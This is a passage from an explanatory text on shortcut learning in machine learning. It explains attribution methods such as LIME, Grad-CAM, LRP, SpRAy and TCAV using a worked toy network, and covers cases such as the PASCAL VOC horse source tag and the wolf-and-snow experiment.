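*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks of graded difficulty, including addition and anagrams. The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more right answers overall, but they still made mistakes on easy items, so users could not identify a level of difficulty at which the models were safe to rely on. They also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had avoided the question, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

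"Less reliable" in the title therefore refers to how errors are distributed and how easily people can anticipate them. A model can be less reliable in this sense and still be more accurate. The study is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because the later models usually differed in their tuning as well.

The newest model Zhou and colleagues tested was GPT-4, from 2023, and developers have since introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes clear progress on tests that require working out what another person believes. GPT-3 largely failed these tests, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solve many of the standard ones. But small changes to the questions still cause failures. The car-wash errors of 2026 suggest that newer models still have no safe level of difficulty.

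### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Models of the same size, trained by the same procedure, can behave differently, although comparisons between sizes usually assume that one model is typical of the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) show this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the original source but behave differently on other data. They trained image networks that differed only in the random choices involved in training, such as the initial weights. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their results varied much more on distorted ones. Models for detecting eye disease also differed on images from a type of camera that was absent from their training data.

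Tu and colleagues got the same pattern when they trained each model five times with different random choices. For the base version of BERT, the standard deviation across runs was 0.1 percentage points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on HANS.

Underspecification means that the same training procedure, run twice on the same data, may produce models that rely on the core feature to different degrees. This can happen even when everyone agrees on the core feature, so it is a separate problem from training data that cannot indicate which feature is right. When this happens, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model. Among the many networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on CelebA, the one with the highest worst-group accuracy before any correction (51%) had an average accuracy of 95.45%. The ConvNext with the highest average accuracy (96.2%) did worse on the worst group.

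A larger model can fit the training data in more ways, so chance may have more effect on which way it learns, but chance affects small models too. A developer who has checked one trained model for shortcuts has to repeat the check after retraining it, even if the code and data are unchanged.

### Are complex models harder to explain?

The standard example for the second claim is a pneumonia model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models was a list of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died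 less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could have tried to correct for asthma. They decided not to use the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

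The simple model in this case made the mistake too, and its simplicity only made the mistake easy to find, though the case is sometimes told as a warning about complex models making foolish mistakes. Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on pneumonia data. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. Their model was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see the asthma term and edit or remove it.

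In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues from cases like this that developers should build models that people can read directly, since a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the original model on every input, it could replace that model. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She reports that, on tables of meaningful features such as age and number of previous arrests, simple models often do as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data carefully.

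Rudin's reason for expecting this resembles underspecification. If many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. D'Amour and colleagues worry about this multiplicity, but Rudin sees it as a reason to look for a better model that is just as accurate.

Critics question whether simple models are understandable and whether understanding is the right goal. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a linear model with thousands of features, or with heavily processed ones, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings could predict its outputs better. But seeing a model's workings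 made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine should put demonstrated accuracy ahead of explanation, because doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands. The asthma rule is a problem for this view if accuracy is measured on past records, because the rule would have passed that test. A trial that used the model's predictions to decide who went home could have exposed the rule, but it would have put patients at risk.

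Rudin's argument is strongest for data like that of Caruana and colleagues, where each column means something to a doctor, and weaker for photographs and text. A single pixel has no meaning that an expert could check, and no short list of rules over pixels comes close to the accuracy of a deep network. Rudin and others have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, but these networks still depend on learned features that people can't interpret. For most image and language models, developers therefore need post hoc explanations to find out why a mistake happened, despite the problem of faithfulness.

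### What size does by itself

Most comparisons of larger and smaller models also vary something else, such as the amount of pre-training data or the type of network. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, isolate the effect of size mathematically for a simple kind of wide network, in which the first layer is random and only the last is trained. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature, such as swapping the boat in a picture for an unrelated truck, and checking how closely the output still follows the original label.

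They start with plain linear regression. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, it learns essentially no spurious correlation in their setting. The wide network does, even with no such penalty in its training, because it behaves like a linear regression that has one. The strength of this built-in penalty is

2 × (input features of each kind / training examples) × r

where r measures how far the network's activation function, which transforms the values inside it, departs from a straight line. The number of weights does not appear. Once the network is wide enough for the result to hold, making it wider changes almost nothing, whereas replacing one activation function with a straighter one nearly eliminated the spurious correlation in their experiment.

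Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data and under some further conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes a model for test performance will therefore accept some of this reliance, because the background helps to identify boats as long as the test pictures have the same backgrounds as the training pictures.

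No such theorem covers the large models now in use, and the available measurements give little support to a general rule about size. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that process both images and text. Size had a correlation of 0.68 with overall performance, but only 0.05 with performance on tests involving several spurious features at once. In comparisons where only the size differed, larger models gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. A larger model is likely to have better average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy could rise or fall, so a developer has to measure it separately.

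## How can the explanation of one prediction expose a shortcut?

An explanation of a single prediction is usually an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For photographs, developers often display the scores as a heatmap. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse" and the heatmap is brightest over lettering in the corner, the developer has reason to suspect a shortcut.

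The methods for making these maps measure different things and require different access to the model. Some require only its inputs and outputs, while others require its weights and activations, which are the values its units compute for a given input.

A network small enough to work out by hand helps to compare them. It has two inputs, "horse" and "tag", each of which is 1 if the picture contains that thing and 0 if it doesn't. It has two hidden units:

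- h1 = 0.5 × horse + 1.5 × tag
- h2 = horse

The output is a score for the class "horse", equal to h1 + 0.5 × h2. If the picture contains both a horse and a tag, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the score is 2.5.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising the object or only its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, ran the classifier again and recorded how its output changed. They then repeated this with the square in other positions. For a square of m × m pixels, the attribution of a pixel is the average, over all the squares that cover it, of

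(score for the original picture − score with the square covered) / m²

Occlusion measures how much the score depends on each region when the rest of the picture stays the same. In the small network, hiding the tag lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.0, so the tag's attribution is 1.5. Hiding the horse lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5, so the horse's attribution is 1.0.

This method needs only the model's outputs, but the model has to run once for every position of the square. The square can also add a feature to the image. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) notes that in pictures of handwritten digits, a grey square on the background might look like a 0 or part of an 8. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels to reduce this risk.

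### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides parts of the input, but it hides many at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which for a photograph has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
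3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are visible, using at most a fixed number of patches.

The last step chooses the linear model g that minimises the sum, over all copies z, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the classifier, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in z, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They approximate how much each patch adds to the probability for pictures close to the original. The small network is itself linear, so LIME would recover its coefficients exactly: 1.0 for the horse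 and 1.5 for the tag.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it was slow when Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, Google's large image network. It also finds only features that correspond to patches of the picture. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no set of patches explains the label, because the colour covers the whole picture. And if the model is far from linear even near the original picture, no linear model will describe it well, although the error of the fit will show this.

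### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

The input gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass, which requires access to the network's internals. In the small network, the gradients are 1.0 for the horse and 1.5 for the tag.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the gradient explains changes in a prediction rather than the prediction itself. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with networks that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient was largest around the ball, where a ball would have changed the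 network's output most, and smaller on the ball itself. It also missed the tunnels that the networks had learned to dig through the wall, though another method detected them.

Gradients can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Once a score has levelled off, a small change to the input no longer affects it. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a plain black picture, and changing it into the real picture x in small steps. As Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, the attribution of pixel i is

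(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the real picture and the baseline, so each one measures how much a pixel contributed to that difference. The attributions therefore depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on it.

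Grad-CAM uses gradients too, but it takes them at a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one. This layer consists of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly the network has detected a certain pattern in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM first gives each map Aₖ a weight, aₖ, equal to the average gradient of the class score over all the cells of the map. The heatmap is then

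max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

computed separately for each cell. For example, suppose one map responds to the outline of a horse with a value of 3 in the middle of the picture and has a weight of 0.2. Another responds to lettering with a value of 2 in the corner and has a weight of 0.5. The heatmap would then be 0.6 in the middle and 1.0 in the corner. Grad-CAM shows which regions contain patterns that raise the score for a class. Its maps are coarse because the grid has far fewer cells than the picture has pixels.

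### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the inputs. It treats the score as an amount of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit j distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit i in the lower layer therefore receives

Rᵢ = the sum over all units j of (zᵢⱼ / the sum of all contributions to j) × Rⱼ

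where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j, usually i's activation times the weight of the connection. This basic rule neither creates nor loses relevance, so the inputs' scores add up to the output.

In the small network, it works as follows:

1. The output of 2.5 consists of 2 from h1 and 0.5 from h2, so these are their relevances.
2. The value of h1 consists of 0.5 from the horse and 1.5 from the tag, so h1 passes 0.5 to the horse and 1.5 to the tag.
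3. Only the horse contributes to h2, so h2 passes its 0.5 to the horse.

The horse's relevance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the tag's is 1.5. Removing the tag lowers h1 to 0.5 and the score to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, a drop of 1.5, which confirms this result.

LRP needs the model's weights and activations, but it takes only one forward and one backward pass. It also requires a choice of rule, because the basic rule can produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. For example, a unit with relevance 1 that received contributions of 1.01 and −1.00 would pass on relevances of 101 and −100. One common variant prevents this by adding a constant, ε, to the size of the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions. With ε = 1, the unit passes on about 1.00 and −0.99, so nearly all of the total relevance is lost. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) uses this variant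 for one of its classifiers despite the loss, because it produced the best heatmaps in the paper's tests.

### Where the methods disagree

The methods agree on the small network because it is linear. Two other networks, each with a single unit, show what can happen otherwise:

- **Either is enough:** score = min(1, horse + tag)
- **Both are needed:** score = max(0, horse + tag − 1)

Each gives a score of 1 to a picture with both a horse and a tag. The table lists the attributions for that picture, horse first and tag second. Integrated Gradients uses a picture with neither as its baseline, and LRP divides the relevance between the two inputs only, ignoring the constant −1.

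| Method | Small linear network | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Input gradient | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When either feature is enough on its own, removing the tag doesn't change the score. LRP still gives the tag half the relevance, because the tag contributed to the sum inside the unit. Both results are correct, but a developer who only tried removing the tag might conclude that the model ignores it.

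LRP and Integrated Gradients have the opposite weakness, since they give the same map for two networks that use the tag in different ways. Samek and Müller describe this as a general limit of heatmaps, which do not show whether features matter separately or only in combination. Adding a tag to a picture that has neither feature would distinguish the two networks. The score would rise from 0 to 1 in the network where either feature is enough, and stay at 0 in the network that needs both.

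### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input that makes the model change its answer. Its purpose is to show what would have to be different for the model to decide otherwise. In its general form, the method searches for the input x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to the model giving x′ a different answer from x

Suppose the small linear network labels a picture "horse" whenever the score is above 1.2. Removing the horse leaves a score of 1.5, so the label stays "horse". Removing the tag instead leaves a score of 1.0, so the label changes. Therefore, only the picture without the tag is a counterfactual.

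Delzer and Bender describe how people use these explanations by comparing the changed input with the original. This can be easier than interpreting a heatmap, because the changed picture shows what was removed as well as where it was. The search for a changed input can use the model's outputs alone, though access to gradients makes it faster. For photographs, the search has to be restricted to realistic pictures. Otherwise it may find a change spread over thousands of pixels that alters the predicted label but is invisible to a person.

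### The horse and the source tag

The best-known shortcut exposed by an attribution map is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. Bach and colleagues first reported it in 2015, and Lapuschkin and colleagues described it more fully in 2019. Both studies used LRP to compare two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics about many small patches of a picture and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC photographs.

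The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures that contain the class above those that do not. Across the whole benchmark, though, the deep network was well ahead, at 72.12% to 59.99%.

In the heatmaps for horses, the deep network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom left corner of the picture. When the researchers looked at that corner, they found a source tag, a line of text that credited the photograph's owner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade.

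The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but classified it as a horse after they added the tag.

These edits are strong evidence that the tag could determine the classifier's answer, but they don't show how much of the 80.45% came from it. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways to recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it also used hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping, and that the horses themselves received relatively little relevance.

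The classifier that relied on the tag was the shallow one, although people often tell the story as a warning about deep learning. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the classifiers differed. First, the deep network was pre-trained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so it had already learned from more varied pictures what horses look like. Second, the shallow classifier, which used Fisher vectors, computed separate statistics for different areas of the picture, so a tag that always appeared in the same corner was an easy signal to use. The first reason fits the evidence that pre-training can make core features easier to use.

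The same comparison revealed a similar problem with boats. The Fisher vector classifier assigned most of the relevance to the water, and it treated people and sails that blocked the view of the water as evidence against a boat. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", while the deep network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. To measure this reliance on surroundings, both studies used the ratio of the average relevance per pixel outside the box annotators drew around the object to the average inside it. A ratio of 2 means a pixel outside the box has, on average, twice the relevance of a pixel inside. The measure is rough because the box around an object at an angle also contains a lot of background.

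### Wolves, huskies and snow

In another famous example, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by snow, to test whether people would notice. Later work often misreports the experiment. Samek and Müller, for instance, cite it as showing that current deep networks distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by snow.

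"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a simple linear classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of Inception. Its 20 training photographs were deliberately chosen so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

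Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations.

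| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the number of students who mentioned the background more than doubled. However, no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look. The test was also fairly easy, because the students had the right training, the shortcut was a visible region of the picture, and the ten examples included both kinds of mistake it caused. Even without explanations, 12 students had thought of the background.

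The same paper also examined a shortcut that nobody had planted. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of the test posts. LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. When it was retrained after people had removed many of these misleading words, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

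The researchers recruited people online with no expertise in machine learning and showed them explanations from both classifiers for a few posts. Most correctly picked the classifier that would do better in the real world, even though the other had higher test accuracy. The task was easier than reading a heatmap in one respect, because an explanation of a text classifier lists the words themselves, and anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

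### From a heatmap to a diagnosis

A heatmap of a photograph shows where the model found its evidence, but a person still has to work out what that evidence was. The location can be misleading. In the PASCAL VOC comparison, much of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance for sheep was on the sheep, but Bach and colleagues concluded that the classifier was responding to the texture of the wool and ignoring the animal's shape. Such a classifier might fail to recognise a shorn sheep or mistake a woollen rug for a sheep.

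Getting from a heatmap to a diagnosis takes four steps, which the horse case illustrates:

1. **Find a suspicious region.** The bottom left corner has high relevance but contains no part of the horse.
2. **Form a hypothesis about the feature.** The obvious candidate is the lettering. The classifier could also be responding to a bright patch, to the grass behind the text, or to anything unusual in that corner.
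3. **Change the input.** Removing the lettering and filling in the grass tests whether the prediction depends on the tag. Adding the tag to a picture of a car tests whether the tag can produce the prediction by itself.
4. **Measure the change in the score.** An edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture provides a comparison, since any edit may change the score a little.

More edits can rule out the other possible causes. If a plain patch of the same size and brightness has no effect, the classifier is not simply detecting a bright area. If the tag has the same effect in another corner, its position does not matter.

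The edit has to actually remove the feature being tested. *LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's explanation of the husky picture for this reason. Replacing a snowy patch with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the classifier's output may hardly change, which would tend to make snow look less important than it is. The evidence that the wolf classifier relied on snow doesn't depend on that one heatmap, because the researchers who trained it had built the correlation between wolves and snow into the training pictures and confirmed its effect on 60 other pictures.

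A successful edit shows that a feature affects the prediction for one picture. Finding out how often the feature matters requires editing many pictures, and clustering their heatmaps can help to choose which ones to edit. Neither editing nor clustering explains why the model learned the feature. For the horses, researchers found the reason by searching the benchmark's photographs, where the tags were much more common on horse pictures than on others.

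## How are shortcuts found across a whole dataset?

A heatmap explains one prediction, and a reasonable heatmap for one picture is weak evidence about the others. Four-fifths of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures had no source tag, so their heatmaps could not reveal that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Someone who read ten random horse heatmaps would have had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no tagged picture. If one picture in a hundred has the spurious feature, the chance of missing it is still 37% after a hundred heatmaps. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training pictures, so nobody can read all the heatmaps.

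People also miss patterns in heatmaps they have examined. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand but missed a shortcut used by the deep network, whose horse heatmaps had looked sound. They later found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), their method for analysing the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

### Grouping similar heatmaps

SpRAy assumes that similar heatmaps come from similar ways of reaching an answer. For each class, it works as follows:

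1. Compute a heatmap for every picture, using LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours in a graph. The strength of a link can be e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance.
4. Use the graph to give each heatmap a few coordinates, so that strongly linked heatmaps end up close together.
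5. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the coordinates.
6. Have a person look at the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster.

The fourth step uses the graph Laplacian, which in Delzer and Bender's version is the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S. S contains the strengths of all the links, D has each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, strongly linked heatmaps have similar numbers in the list. SpRAy uses each heatmap's numbers in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as its coordinates.

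Suppose there are four heatmaps. A and B highlight a tag, and C and D highlight a horse. The link within each pair has strength 0.9, and every link between the pairs has strength 0.05, so the strengths of each heatmap's links add up to 1. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The first eigenvector assigns the same number to all four heatmaps, so it can't separate them. The second assigns 1 to A and B and −1 to C and D, which separates the two strategies. The jump from 0.2 to 1.9 is called an eigengap. It comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two clusters.

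Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the remaining two, it was on source tags, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. One spurious feature can therefore produce two clusters if it appears in different places, so clusters don't correspond exactly to strategies.

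The overlooked shortcut was the padding in aeroplane pictures. The deep network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. Large eigengaps led the researchers to this class, and they then found that changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

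### Coloured digits

Delzer and Bender illustrate the method with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros are red, and all the remaining digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros form two clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, ran a harder version of this test. They made ten datasets, one per digit, and in each coloured only a fifth of that digit's examples. They trained a network on each dataset, and accuracy on clean digits was 98% to 99%. They then tested each network with every digit coloured the same way. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30% and the heatmaps split clearly, so SpRAy detected a shortcut that the network used. The network for 8 also mistook many coloured digits for 8, but its heatmaps showed no split. For 1, the heatmaps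 split although the colour caused relatively little confusion.

These results depended on keeping the red, green and blue parts of each heatmap separate. Researchers often add them together for display, but doing so here would have hidden the feature they were looking for.

One could also look for unusual activations without using heatmaps. Anders and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by adding a grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. An existing method that searches activations for outliers did barely better than chance at finding the patched pictures. It found them perfectly in a second version, where the researchers put the patch on pictures of other objects and relabelled them as aeroplanes. In the first version, a patched picture still contains an aeroplane, so its activations look much like those of any other aeroplane picture. Anders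 and colleagues conclude that finding shortcuts requires more insight into the model, though they did not run SpRAy on the same pictures.

### What SpRAy found in ImageNet

With 1,000 classes, even comparing eigengaps by hand is too slow. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, τ. They clustered the class's heatmaps in several ways, measured how far apart the clusters were relative to the spread within them, and averaged the results. A high τ suggests that the network, a standard image classifier called VGG16, used very different strategies for different pictures of the same class.

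To test the score, they searched 103 classes by hand for possible shortcuts: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the 20 highest, τ was a strong indicator of which classes contained a possible shortcut. In the other two sets it was close to useless. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained possible shortcuts, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a class has none. The researchers acknowledge that the test also depends on their own judgement of what counts as a shortcut.

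Inspecting the clusters turned up these candidates, among others:

| Class | What the pictures in the cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same laptop from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid |
| Garbage truck | A watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | Mannequins, with high relevance on their heads |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the middle of the picture |
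| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

The swimming trunks example shows why the last step needs a person. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious cluster came third out of 32. The suspicious cluster separated best when the researchers clustered relevance in an intermediate layer of the network, while the laptops and mountain bikes, whose artifacts are simpler, separated best in the pixels.

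A feature found by clustering may be harmless. To test for harm, Anders and colleagues took 100 of the classes and added several of the candidate features to every validation picture. The garbage truck watermark reduced accuracy only slightly. A pattern of jigsaw pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse, but whether that pattern is spurious is debatable, because it is the only thing that makes many of the pictures in that class jigsaw puzzles.

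### Testing a named concept

Once someone suspects a feature, they can test how much it matters to a whole class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) and a test called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A CAV is a direction in a model's internal activations that stands for a concept a person has defined with examples. The person can choose the concept and its examples after the model is trained, and the concept does not have to occupy a particular region of an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" mattered when a model recognised a doctor, which a map of important pixels would not answer directly.

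To fit the vector, researchers collect pictures with the concept and pictures without it, and record the activations of one layer for each. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The model's sensitivity to the concept for a given picture is

∇f(a) · v

where a is the picture's activations in that layer and ∇f(a) is the gradient of the class score with respect to them. It measures how quickly the score rises when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which this sensitivity is positive. It counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept that raises every score by a trivial amount gets the maximum of 1. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so the test includes a comparison with vectors fitted to random sets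 of pictures.

A simpler way to get a vector is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it. In the small horse-and-tag network from the previous section, the hidden units are (2, 1) for a horse with a tag and (0.5, 1) for a horse without one, so the difference is (1.5, 0). The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden units is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 1.5, the same amount the score falls when the tag is removed.

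Delzer and Bender advise taking the pictures with and without the tag from the same class. If the pictures without a tag also have no horse, their hidden values are (0, 0), the difference is (2, 1), and the sensitivity is 2.5. This difference vector reflects the horse as well as the tag.

### Why a covariance-based vector can resist noise

Delzer and Bender prefer a vector that Pahde and colleagues (2025) proposed. It is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. When the label is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, this vector equals the difference between averages used above.

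The classifier's boundary can point in a different direction from the concept because the classifier is trained to separate the examples as well as possible, which may involve units the concept does not affect. Suppose that one unit's value is the tag plus the brightness of the picture, and a second unit's value is the brightness alone, which varies independently of the tag. The best way to detect the tag is to subtract the second unit from the first, so the classifier gives the direction (1, −1). But adding a tag to a picture changes only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0), which the covariance gives with enough examples.

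If the rest of the network uses only the second unit, the gradient is (0, 1). The classifier's vector gives a sensitivity of −1, which would suggest that the tag counts against the class. The covariance-based vector gives 0, which is correct because the tag has no effect on the output. According to Delzer and Bender, Pahde and colleagues confirmed experimentally that their vector follows the concept better when the activations are noisy. The covariance-based vector can still be wrong if brightness correlates with the tag in the chosen examples.

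### Heatmaps for one concept at a time

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) combines heatmaps with concepts. It runs the backward pass of LRP but lets relevance flow only through selected channels. Each channel is a part of a layer that responds to one learned pattern. In the small network, selecting only the second hidden unit gives a heatmap that shows the horse but not the tag.

This helps when several features occupy the same part of a picture. A background's texture and colour cast cover the same pixels, so an ordinary heatmap cannot distinguish them, but different channels may respond to each. Researchers can also use CRP maps as the input to SpRAy. CRP works best if each channel responds to a single concept that people can recognise, but this will not always be true. The first hidden unit in the example responds to both the horse and the tag.

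### Features that are enough to trigger a class

A CAV requires someone to name the concept first. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for spurious features without naming them in advance. They computed what they call neural PCA components, which build on principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which data vary most. They then visualised these components to identify the spurious features, so people did not have to mark the relevant pixels in each picture.

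Neuhaus and colleagues count a spurious feature as harmful only if its presence alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class. For example, a classifier would have to label an image of a mannequin with no stole as "stole". They report finding such features in ImageNet, and they built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet to measure how much any ImageNet classifier relies on them.

This is better evidence of a practical problem than a cluster of heatmaps, because it shows the model giving a wrong answer. But the test can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. For example, the tag in the previous section's "both are needed" network would appear harmless, because it has no effect without a horse.

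### Shortcuts that people cannot see

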